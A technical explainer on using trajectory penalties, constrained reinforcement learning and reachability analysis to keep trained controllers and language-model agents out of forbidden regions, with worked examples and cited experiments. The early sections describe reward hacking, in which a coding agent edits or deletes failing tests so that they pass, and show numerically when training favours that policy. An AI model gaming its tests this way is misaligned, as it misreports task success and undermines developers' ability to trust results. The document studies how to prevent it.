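# Penalising trajectories during training to keep a learned system out of forbidden regions

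## What is a trajectory penalty, and what can it mean to exclude a region?

A trajectory penalty is a term that designers add to the training objective to lower a system's score whenever its behaviour enters a region they want it to stay out of. Engineers have long trained controllers this way, by giving a large negative score for falling over or hitting a wall. Developers of language models now similarly penalise harmful text and cheating on tasks. The penalty applies only during training, so afterwards only what the system has learned can keep it out of the region.

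### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step the system is in a state, which describes its situation. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that the policy collects more reward. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run.

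*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a shelf with a ledge at one end. The robot's state is its position, and it can drive forwards, drive backwards or stand still. If it crosses the ledge, it falls at a constant speed, with no further control, until it hits the ground and breaks. The forbidden region is the ground. The robot loses points for time on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains points while it falls. Near the ledge, the best-scoring move is therefore to drive off, unless the designers also penalise hitting the ground.

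Text generation fits the same scheme. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The reward comes only at the end. When the model acts as an agent that runs commands on a computer, the output of those commands also becomes part of the text. Suppose a developer gives such an agent a faulty program and a set of tests, and rewards it if the tests pass. The agent can repair the program, but it may also be able to delete the failing check from the test file. Both trajectories earn the full reward, but the second is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task.

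*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a closely related case, in which a policy that solves its benchmark and a policy that passes by reading the unit tests may get the same reward. The paper treats this as an instance of underspecification, meaning that many different solutions satisfy the training objective equally well. A penalty is an extra requirement that helps select among them.

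### The penalised objective

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $F$ for the forbidden region. Training with a trajectory penalty tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ is a cost, in the simplest case 1 when the state lies in $F$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Costs are discounted in the same way, so a cost a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. *Hista and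 Numca* sets $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, which removes the discounting.

Summing over steps is one of several ways to define the cost. In the shelf example, the run ends at the first failure, so the cost has a single term, which is zero exactly when the robot never hits the ground. Fel and colleagues note that designers can replace the sum with a mean, which penalises the average over a trajectory, or a maximum, which penalises its worst moment.

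A made-up example shows how the reward and the penalty interact. Suppose the coding agent can succeed by honest repair in 60% of tasks, editing the tests always works, and we subtract $\lambda$ once for each trajectory that contains an edit, with no discounting. A policy that always works honestly scores 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a policy that always edits the tests scores 0.5. But a policy that repairs what it can and edits the tests in the remaining 40% of cases scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so training will favour it. The honest policy is the best of the three only if $\lambda$ is above 1. A designer who wants a firm limit can instead maximise reward under the constraint that expected cost is at most some $\varepsilon$. Fel and colleagues point out that a penalty of finite weight need not enforce that constraint exactly. However, for idealised controllers and a limit of zero, Massiani and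 colleagues prove that some finite penalty is large enough under stated conditions.

In practice $c_t$ is the output of a detector. For the robot, a contact sensor is enough, and for the coding agent, a rule could compare the test file before and after the run. The region may also lie inside the network. As the network processes an input, its internal units take on numerical values called activations, and the pattern of activations is the network's representation of the input and the situation. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. The most common kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, which gives a score for, say, "this text is harmful" or "this run is cheating". Training can penalise the policy for high scores just as it penalises the robot for hitting the ground.

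The subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$, the most important part of the formula for what follows, means that the average is over trajectories the current policy produces. Murphy writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action it did and the probability that the environment responds as it did. If any factor is zero, the trajectory contributes nothing to the average, however bad it would have been. Small factors have nearly the same effect, because training estimates the average from a finite sample of runs. A trajectory with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a hundred thousand sampled runs, and if it never appears, its penalty has no effect on training.

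Suppose that every training run of the shelf robot starts close to the far end and that the policy soon learns to park there. Its behaviour beside the ledge then doesn't affect its score, so two policies that behave the same near the far end score equally well, even if one of them would drive straight off the ledge. Which one training produces depends on how the network generalises to positions it never visited. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes a similar point about networks that learn to tell safe states from unsafe ones. A low loss at sampled states does not guarantee correct classification between the samples or outside the training distribution, the range of situations that the network met in training.

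### Doomed before forbidden

In control theory, the reachable set is every state a system can arrive at from a given set of starting points under a given set of inputs. People who argue about whether a system "can" do something often leave out the starting points or the inputs. For the bare shelf robot, the inputs are the motor commands, and the ground is reachable from everywhere on the shelf. Once training has fixed the policy, the policy determines the motor commands, and the remaining inputs come from outside, such as a shove or a patch of oil. Without those outside inputs, a robot with a good policy cannot reach the ground. For a language model with fixed parameters, the outside inputs are mostly text.

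Massiani and colleagues define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. In the shelf example, the kernel is the shelf. A robot halfway through its fall has not touched the ground, so it is not yet in the forbidden region, but no command can save it. States like this make up the backward reachable tube, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines as the states from which the system will inevitably enter the failure set within a given time, whatever the controls, under the worst disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from a backward reachable set, which holds the states from which a system can arrive at exactly one chosen moment. The tube covers arrival at any moment up to the time limit, and safety analysis needs it because a crash at any moment counts.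 With no time limit and no disturbances, every state belongs to either the tube or the kernel, but not both.

The shelf robot stops instantly, which no real robot does. If it had momentum, the doomed region would extend onto the shelf. A vehicle at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) subtracts this from the remaining distance to find the states that are safe. At 2 metres per second, with maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 1 metre. A robot moving at that speed 0.8 metres from the ledge still has all its wheels on the shelf but will go over. At half the speed it needs only 25 centimetres and can stop in time. A check on position alone would pass both robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the same kind of example, with a car that approaches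 a wall too fast to stop.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes two consequences. First, the tube depends on the dynamics, unlike the forbidden region. Worn brakes enlarge the tube even though the ledge has not moved, so a boundary that a system learned with one body or set of tools may be wrong for another. Second, a short proof shows that the best policies under a strict ban on the forbidden region are exactly the best policies under a strict ban on its whole tube. Any policy that enters the tube ends in failure, so a policy that never fails has never entered it. Designers can therefore keep a system out of the tube by banning only the forbidden region, without knowing where the tube lies, provided that the ban has no exceptions and training finds a best policy.

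Under the bare account in *Hista and Numca*, language models have hardly any doomed states, because every token is available at every step, including the one that ends the text, so a model can always stop before it enters the forbidden region. Tools can create doomed states. If the coding agent starts a background script that will overwrite the test file in a minute, and it lacks permission to cancel the script, the edit is unavoidable from that moment, even though the file is still intact.

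### Four senses of "excluded"

The claim that training has excluded a region can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Optimal avoidance* means that the best policy under the penalised objective never enters the region. This is a property of the objective and the environment, and one can sometimes prove it mathematically. It applies to a trained system only to the extent that training finds the best policy, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their result holds when a neural network replaces the ideal controller.

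*Rarity* means that the trained policy seldom enters the region in situations like those in training. Ordinary evaluations measure rarity, which is a matter of degree. A coding agent that edits its tests in one task out of 100,000 would pass most evaluations, but it would edit its tests about a hundred times over ten million tasks. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks, so it may change if users bring harder ones, on which honest repair fails more often.

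*Unreachability* means that no allowed input leads the trained system into the region, so its reachable set and the region do not overlap. One counterexample refutes the claim, however improbable the input. Unreachability implies a zero rate of entry in training-like situations if those situations are among the allowed inputs, but a zero rate there does not imply unreachability, because other allowed inputs may still lead into the region. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, found that short prompts can make some of a language model's least likely next tokens the most likely. For a robot, the claim also requires starting states inside the viability kernel, because no policy can keep the robot out of the region from any other state.

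*Absence* means that the network no longer encodes what it would need to enter the region, such as the recipe for a poison or the knowledge that the test file exists and can be edited. This is the hardest sense to establish, because when a probe finds nothing, the concept may still persist in a form that a different probe would recover. Absence is also not always desirable. A robot that stops short of a ledge has to encode where the ledge is, and Fel and colleagues observe that a model must recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. They therefore distinguish erasing a concept from ceasing to rely on it. Under the second standard, a program that screens job applicants may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on it.

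Of these, a trajectory penalty directly optimises only something close to rarity. The second term of the objective is the average penalty, as measured by a detector, over the training situations and the current policy's own behaviour in them. Training will leave some penalised behaviour in place wherever the reward for it outweighs the penalty. The formula does not include optimal avoidance, unreachability or absence. If a penalised system has any of these properties, the reason is the size of the penalty, the range of training situations, the quality of the detector, or the way the network generalises. It remains to ask how far each of these factors can be made to produce those properties.

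## How large must a penalty be?

In the previous section's invented example, the coding agent stopped editing its tests only once the penalty exceeded 1, the reward for completing a task. A system that collects rewards for a while before it fails can need a far larger penalty. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty can be enough for an idealised controller, and gave a formula for its size. Trained neural networks often don't achieve this result, partly because the penalties given by the formula can be too large to train with.

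### Why a finite penalty is enough

The proof relates two problems. The constrained problem is to find the controller with the highest return, the discounted sum of its rewards, among those that never fail from any state in the viability kernel. The penalised problem allows every controller, including those that fail, but subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ on failure. The penalty is discounted like the rewards, so a run that fails at step $T$ loses $\lambda\gamma^T$.

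A value function gives the highest score a controller can get from each state. Massiani and colleagues call the value function of the penalised problem *safe* if every controller that achieves it avoids failure from every state in the kernel and also solves the constrained problem. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same state, and that rewards are bounded. They also assume that failure is absorbing, meaning that it ends the run. Runs start inside the kernel, and a system that leaves it fails within some maximum time $T_f$, whatever the controller does. Under these assumptions, they prove that there is a finite threshold $\lambda^\star$ above which every penalty produces a safe value function.

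If a controller leaves the kernel at some point, a safe controller can copy it until just before it leaves, collecting the same rewards, and then stay inside, because every state in the kernel offers some way to do so. From then on, the unsafe controller collects at most the highest available reward for at most $T_f$ steps, and then loses at least $\lambda\gamma^{T_f}$. The safe controller incurs no penalty and collects at least the lowest return that the best safe behaviour earns from any state in the kernel. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the unsafe controller's maximum return without limit and doesn't change the safe controller's minimum, so above some finite $\lambda$ the unsafe controller always scores lower.

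When the penalty is large enough, all the best controllers are safe. Safe controllers incur no penalty, so the penalised score ranks them by reward alone, and the best of them also solves the constrained problem. A still larger penalty lowers only the scores of unsafe controllers, so in theory a penalty cannot be too large.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the threshold in the theorem is

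$$\lambda^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, and the fraction beside it adds up that reward over the longest possible time between leaving the kernel and failure. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return of the best safe behaviour from any state in the kernel. $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel and the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. A penalty above $\lambda^\star$ is certain to work, though a smaller one may work too. Designers can seldom calculate $\lambda^\star$ because they rarely know the kernel or the time to failure.

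The assumption of a maximum time to failure is restrictive, because in smooth models of motion a system that starts very close to the edge of the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are wrong about what happens near the edge. For instance, a standard model of walking implies that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps, but real robots and people do not fall this way.

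### Delayed harm

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that a safe route earns 0.5 a step for ever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A risky route earns 1 a step for $T$ steps and then fails. Its rewards are worth $10(1-0.9^T)$ and its penalty costs $0.9^T\lambda$, so the safe route is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{10(1-0.9^T)-5}{0.9^T} = \frac{5}{0.9^T}-10.$$

If failure comes after 10 steps, the risky rewards are worth 6.5 and discounting leaves 35% of the penalty, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 4.3. If failure comes after 20 steps, the rewards are worth 8.8 and only 12% of the penalty is left, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 31. For failure after 50 steps, the threshold is 960, and after 100 steps it is about 188,000.

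Discounting causes almost all of this growth. The risky route's rewards total at most 10 after discounting, but each step of delay reduces the discounted penalty by a tenth, so designers have to raise $\lambda$ exponentially with the delay. A penalty that deters quick failures may therefore not deter slow ones. With $\lambda = 10$, the best policy avoids the route that fails after 10 steps but takes the one that fails after 20.

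*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes the same comparison but applies a penalty at every step after failure, forever. In the 10-step example, this penalty must exceed about 0.43 per step. Discounted to the moment of failure, these penalties total 4.3, so the two calculations agree.

A discount factor closer to 1 usually helps. At 0.99 the safe route is worth 50, and designers need a penalty only if the risky route lasts at least 69 steps. But a longer horizon can also make failure more attractive if the robot loses reward in safe states, as the shelf robot does. Massiani and colleagues plot the case of a shelf one unit long, a robot that covers 0.2 units per unit of time, and a fall that lasts one unit of time. Their formula gives a threshold of about 59 when the controller's time horizon is 0.2, 4.4 when it is 1, and 5.4 when it is 10.

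They also recommend penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. In the 20-step example, the threshold drops from 31 to about 11 if a detector applies the penalty after 10 steps and the risky route keeps earning until step 20. If the detector applies it at the start, a penalty of 3.8 is enough. The difficulty is that someone must first identify the doomed states, for instance by computing a reachable set.

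The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they reward only the target state, where the satellite holds its position at the right distance, any penalty above zero is enough. They then reward it for being near the right distance at any speed. A satellite moving too fast to recover can now collect reward before it fails, and the threshold rises to 111, over a hundred times the reward for one step. A third version subtracts reward for high speed and thruster use, even in safe states, and raises the threshold to 136. Designers often choose rewards like the last two because they guide learning better than a single reward at the goal.

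*ROSARL* (2023) describes an algorithm that updates an estimate of the necessary penalty as the agent learns, and uses it as the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. One of the test environments is a small grid with lava, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. Designers would otherwise have to set the penalty for lava by hand.

### Policies that keep some randomness

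Many learning algorithms keep the policy random so that it tries varied actions and explores better. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and weight it by a number called the temperature. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, works this way. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee of exact safety does not extend to such policies.

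With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's long-term score and $\alpha$ is the temperature. This probability is never zero under a finite penalty, so a robot at the ledge always has some chance of driving off, and no finite penalty gives exact viability. However, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, every penalty above some finite threshold keeps the probability of each action that leaves the kernel at or below $\delta$. A large enough penalty also brings the policy arbitrarily close to the best random policy that uses only safe actions.

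The tolerance applies to each decision, so small risks add up over a run. A policy that faces a dangerous choice a thousand times, and takes the fatal action with probability 0.001 each time, fails in 63% of runs. The penalty needed to meet a given tolerance also grows with temperature. With one safe and one unsafe action, keeping the probability of the unsafe one at 0.001 requires a gap of 6.9 between their scores at temperature 1 and 13.8 at temperature 2. In a small grid world with a cliff, *Viability of Future Actions* finds that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

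Designers can avoid this problem after training by deploying the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action. The paper proves that the mode is exactly safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. Randomness in training can help, because it favours states in which many actions are still safe, which tend to lie away from the edge of the kernel. In one experiment, the reward encouraged a pendulum to lean at 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it up, and a penalty applied if it fell past 90 degrees. The researchers trained without disturbances, then tested the mode with random noise of up to half the motor's maximum command. Policies trained at temperature 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes. Those trained at 0.5 avoided it in every episode, but they leaned less and so earned less reward.

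The same experiment was less reliable on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Even without noise, the average success rate of the policy's mode was between 89% and 100%, depending on the temperature. The researchers attribute much of the variation between runs to training that settled on suboptimal policies.

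### Limits on average cost

Avoiding every failure is not always possible. In traffic, another driver may cause a collision whatever a car's controller does. If no state is safe against every disturbance, Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure will harm performance, and they suggest limiting risk instead. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the system maximises reward while keeping expected cost within a budget, $\beta$. A budget of zero restores the strict ban of the safe value function theorem.

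The standard training method treats the penalty weight as an adjustable price. After each round of training, this Lagrangian method compares the policy's expected cost $J_C$ with the budget and updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \beta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 40 and $\eta = 0.01$, the weight rises by 0.15. It keeps rising while the policy is over budget and falls when the policy is under it, so designers don't have to guess the right value in advance.

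With a budget above zero, though, even the correct penalty may not single out the intended policy. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one decision, between an action that earns nothing and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. The intended policy takes the second action with 10% probability, the most the budget allows. Only one penalty makes this policy optimal, and it makes the two actions equally good, so always failing and never failing are also optimal. The best policy always fails if the penalty is slightly lower and never fails if it is slightly higher.

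The weight itself can jump in a related way. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the weight is zero while the cost is below budget and the maximum allowed value as soon as the cost exceeds it, even when cost is measured perfectly. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes the change gradual. Small updates like the one above also soften the jump, but they respond late, which can make the weight swing back and forth. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses these oscillations with a feedback controller that regulates the cost by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. It shows that the classic update is a special case of this controller. The method was tested only in simulation.

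A limit on average cost can also hide rare disasters. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every run meets a budget of 25, but so does one that incurs nothing in 99% of runs and 2,500 in the rest. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, instead limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 10%, the first policy averages 25 and the second averages 250, ten times the budget. This approach depends on how well training can estimate the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the estimation error can grow as the chosen fraction shrinks, so the method is least reliable for the rarest disasters.

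### What happens in practice

Some older experiments still had many violations because their penalties were small. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to move as fast as possible within limits on joint position and speed. Their hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever the arm broke a limit. Their soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of its permitted position or speed. At 240 decisions per second, the arm broke a limit in 52.7% of runs with the hard penalty and 8.0% with the soft one. At 20 decisions per second, the figures were 41.5% and 1.2%.

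These results are consistent with the theorem. The hard penalty took away at most the reward for that step, which is a weak deterrent if a brief violation allows faster motion afterwards. The soft penalty began well before the limit and left fewer violations, but it also discouraged fast motion that was safe. At 240 decisions per second, the arm averaged 51% of its maximum speed with the soft penalty and 71% with the hard one. Kiemel and Kröger's own method calculates the safe accelerations and restricts the network to them. It reached 91% with no violations.

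A larger penalty can stop a system from doing its task. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, another older set of experiments, describes agents in SafeLife, a grid game where they must do a job without damaging nearby patterns of living cells. When the job was to remove patterns, the exact penalty weight made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, performance fell quickly, and damage approached zero only once the agents had largely stopped doing the task. No weight in between gave both good performance and little damage.

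Results were worse on the other two SafeLife tasks. When the task was to create patterns, every agent in the sweep had a lower overall score than an agent that did nothing. When the task was to reach an exit, larger penalties reduced the damage. But the agents did not learn at any penalty weight to walk reliably through robust patterns and avoid fragile ones, and a larger penalty cannot make up for failing to learn that distinction.

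Large penalties also interfere with learning. Suppose a beginner on the safe route from the earlier example slips at the start in 1% of attempts, and the penalty is 960, the amount needed to deter failures 50 steps away. Its expected score is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 960, or about −4.7, so it would do better by standing still, which scores zero. With a penalty of 4.4, its expected score would be about 4.9, and it would keep practising. A skilled policy never slips and would score 5 under either penalty, but a learner that has stopped moving may never become skilled.

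Neural networks add a further problem because they estimate scores inside and outside the kernel with the same parameters, whereas the proof treats those scores as independent. A huge penalty beyond the ledge can therefore also lower the network's estimates for safe positions beside it. Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per violation. It started the penalised quadrotor from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration early in training.

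Recent benchmarks show that adjusting the penalty weight during training helps but does not reliably keep a policy within its cost limit. *CRAX* (2026) tests algorithms in eight simulated environments and counts a policy as safe if its cost stays below 25. An algorithm that subtracts costs from the reward at a fixed weight reached a compromise between reward and cost, with no guarantee of meeting the limit. A Lagrangian version of the same kind of algorithm, which adjusts the weight during training, had the highest share of safe results and was the only baseline to meet every limit on the two harder levels.

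The tests by Keswani and colleagues are less favourable. They ran four Lagrangian baselines on ten tasks, again with a limit of 25, and the average cost after training was over the limit in 14 of the 40 cases. Their own method, which constrains the worst runs, met the limit on all ten tasks. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit of 0.1, no method met the limit, including theirs. They attribute this to traffic that no controller could have predicted. A policy that meets a limit above zero may still enter the forbidden region regularly.

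*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an adaptive penalty with a hard override. The learned policy chooses how long to wait before its next control update, and a separate safety check looks one step ahead. In the main method, the check overrides unsafe choices, so there are no violations by construction. In the comparison, failing the same check only adds to a Lagrangian penalty. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalised policy broke the limit up to 35.4% of the time even at the best point in training, and 59.35% of the time by the end. On a pendulum, the final rate was 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points, which means that some training runs violated the limit almost constantly and others hardly ever. The penalised policies were also more cautious than the overridden policy, choosing waiting times that were 21 to 52% shorter on average. However, the override's guarantee applies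 only to the policy and check together, so a policy trained this way may still choose unsafe actions if someone removes the check.

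## Can training penalise everything a system could reach?

A penalty on sampled failures acts only on trajectories that appear in training. In small control problems, designers can instead compute a set that contains every state the controller could reach from given starting points, and penalise the overlap between that set and the forbidden region. If training brings the overlap to zero, none of those starting points leads into the region, including those that training never sampled. Engineers call this proof a certificate. It applies only to a mathematical model of the system, and so far only to small networks.

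### A worked example in one dimension

Let $x$ be the shelf robot's position in metres, with the ledge at 1.2, so the forbidden region is every position from 1.2 upwards. The robot may start anywhere between −1 and 1. At each step its controller moves it by $w\max(0,x)$, so its next position is

$$x' = x + w\max(0,x).$$

The function $\max(0,x)$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a standard component of neural networks. The controller is therefore a network with one neuron and one adjustable weight, $w$.

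With $w = 0.5$, a robot that starts below zero stays where it is, and one that starts at a positive $x$ moves to $1.5x$. The reachable set after one step runs from −1 to 1.5, and the part from 1.2 to 1.5 is forbidden. Only starts above 0.8, which make up 10% of the range, go over the ledge. Five random starts would all miss that 10% of the range 59% of the time, and a penalty on sampled failures would then leave $w$ unchanged. Calculating the reachable set finds its overlap with the forbidden region every time.

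Training also needs a number that measures how bad the overlap is. One option is to scale the starting range to $[-r, r]$ and find the value $r^\star$ at which the reachable set just touches the ledge. The furthest position is $1.5r$, which reaches the ledge at 1.2 when $r^\star = 0.8$. Taking $1 - r^\star$ as the loss gives 0.2. A negative loss means that the starting range could grow before contact, so the whole range is safe.

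For other weights above −1, $r^\star = 1.2/(1+w)$. At $w = 0.5$ the loss rises with $w$ at a rate of $1.2/1.5^2 = 0.53$, so a gradient step of size 0.75 lowers $w$ by 0.4, to 0.1. The reachable set now ends at 1.1, $r^\star$ is 1.09, and no start leads over the ledge.

This proof covers only one step. A robot that starts at 1 moves to 1.1 and then to 1.21, which is over the ledge. Designers can compute reachable sets for more steps, or they can require the reachable set to lie inside the starting set. The same argument then applies at every later step, so the robot stays in the starting set forever, and the set is called forward-invariant. Here, any $w$ between −2 and 0 meets this requirement.

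### Training with exact reachable sets

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, carry out this procedure for networks with up to 240 neurons. Some earlier methods used a verifier to find unsafe points and then penalised them. Chung and Kousik object that correcting some points can make others unsafe, so that training never finishes. Their loss instead depends on the whole reachable set.

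The designers first write the starting set and the forbidden region as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient from −1 to 1. The range from −1 to 1 in the example has centre 0 and one vector of length 1. A hybrid zonotope adds coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the coefficients together. The two-valued coefficients select different pieces of the set, so the set can have dents or separate parts.

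The method then passes the starting set through the network. The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, and one two-valued coefficient chooses between them. Each neuron therefore adds one such coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. The result is exactly the set of possible outputs, provided that every neuron's input stays within a range the designers fix in advance. Its description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas in the same group's previous method it grew exponentially.

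The method then intersects the reachable set with the forbidden region. Chung and Kousik compute $r^\star$ as in the example, because gradient descent cannot use a yes-or-no check for overlap. Computing $r^\star$ means solving a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises $r$ under linear constraints with some variables restricted to −1 or 1. The two sets are disjoint exactly when $r^\star$ exceeds 1.

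However, a small change in the weights may leave the solution of such a program unchanged, so its gradient is often zero or undefined. For the training loss, Chung and Kousik therefore let the two-valued variables take any value in between and add a smoothing term. This gives a linear program that is quick to solve and has a useful gradient. Without the smoothing term, the relaxed program can only overestimate the danger. In the one-neuron example, relaxation replaces the bent line of the ReLU between −1 and 1 with the triangle that encloses it, and $r^\star$ falls from 0.8 to 0.76.

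Every five training iterations, a solver checks the original sets with the two-valued variables restored. Training stops when the solver proves that there is no overlap. The worst-case time for this check doubles with each extra two-valued variable, but it took only 0.3 seconds for a network with one layer of 240 neurons and 1.4 seconds for three layers of 80. Another verifier could replace the solver.

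Chung and Kousik timed the method on networks with two inputs and two outputs, which they had first trained to approximate a known function. In every case, training moved the reachable set out of the forbidden square. The largest networks took about 48 seconds on a desktop computer. With 20 neurons, the new method took 0.1 seconds and the previous one almost 27 minutes. After the initial training, these runs used only the collision loss, and Chung and Kousik don't report how well the corrected networks still approximated the function. A network can satisfy the collision loss trivially by giving the same safe output for every input, so designers who want useful behaviour have to add a task loss.

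They also trained two controllers. One drives a double integrator, a point mass whose state is its position and velocity and whose controller sets its acceleration. After 625 training iterations, which took 12.6 seconds, a network with three hidden neurons kept the mass inside an irregular safe region forever, because every step from inside the region also ended inside it. With a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser, training did not reach a safe solution.

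The other controller parks a drifting car between obstacles. The car's equations of motion were treated as unknown, so a second network, with four hidden layers of six neurons, learned to predict the car's path from data. The initial plan hit the obstacles, but training produced a safe one after 80 iterations, which took 13.7 seconds.

### Faster methods with looser bounds

Most other methods compute a simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If this larger set avoids the forbidden region, so does the reachable set. But the larger set may touch the region even when the reachable set does not, in which case a safe controller fails the check.

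Suppose a different controller moves the shelf robot by $0.3 - 0.5\max(0,x)$, so it drives forwards at first and backs up near the ledge. From starts between −1 and 1, its next position is always between −0.7 and 0.8. The simplest bounding method, interval arithmetic, calculates the range of each quantity separately. The position is at most 1 and the movement is at most 0.3, so the bound on the next position is 1.3, which is past the ledge. The robot can't reach 1.3, because it moves by 0.3 only when its position is zero or less. Dividing the starting range into four equal cells and bounding each one separately lowers the bound to 1.05, which proves that the step is safe. Eight cells lower it to 0.925, which is inside the starting range and so proves that the robot never leaves that range.

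Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, used bounds of this kind in training. They simulated a rectangular robot that moves and turns in two rooms joined by a corridor, so its state is two coordinates and a heading. They first trained the networks on 500 collision-free trajectories. To retrain them, they divided the safe positions into cells, computed a bound on where the robot could be one step after starting in each cell, and penalised the part of that bound outside the safe cells. The algorithm subdivided only the cells where a violation was possible. For one controller it used 6,990 cells, while a uniform grid of the same fineness would have needed at least 14,000.

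After 50 rounds, the volume outside the safe cells had fallen by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for the three controllers, but it never reached zero. The remaining volume could come from real collisions, loose bounds or both. It still gives an upper limit on violations and shows where they could occur. Retraining also raised the task loss by 6 to 7%. The best controller had the same network design as the second-best but used finer cells. Their penalty weights also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cells.

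In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute a box around the reachable positions at each time step, and repeat this at every training iteration. They use CROWN, an algorithm that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. The loss penalises the boxes' overlap with obstacles, distance from the goal and size. After training, the boxes overlapped no obstacles over many steps.

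Their first test was a unicycle model with three state variables, which had to pass two obstacles in 24 steps from a start known to within 0.1 in each variable. A linear controller avoided the obstacles in all the sampled runs, but its boxes touched one of them, so its safety was not proved. The boxes for a network with 64 hidden neurons cleared both. In another test, they trained two controllers with different weights on box size. The controllers behaved almost identically, but the one with the larger weight had much tighter boxes, so training can make a controller easier to verify while hardly changing what it does.

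The same method worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps. The only training time Chaudhury and colleagues give is 44.5 seconds, for a different system, a simple oscillator. They note that their loss is still a soft penalty, so training may end with a controller that fails the specification, and the check on the final boxes reveals any such failure.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends the calculation to much larger state spaces. Its software, DiffReach, combines CROWN for neural networks with Taylor models for equations of motion. A Taylor model is a polynomial approximation plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. DiffReach tracks how the state variables depend on one another, which the interval calculation above ignored, and runs many calculations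 in parallel on a graphics processor.

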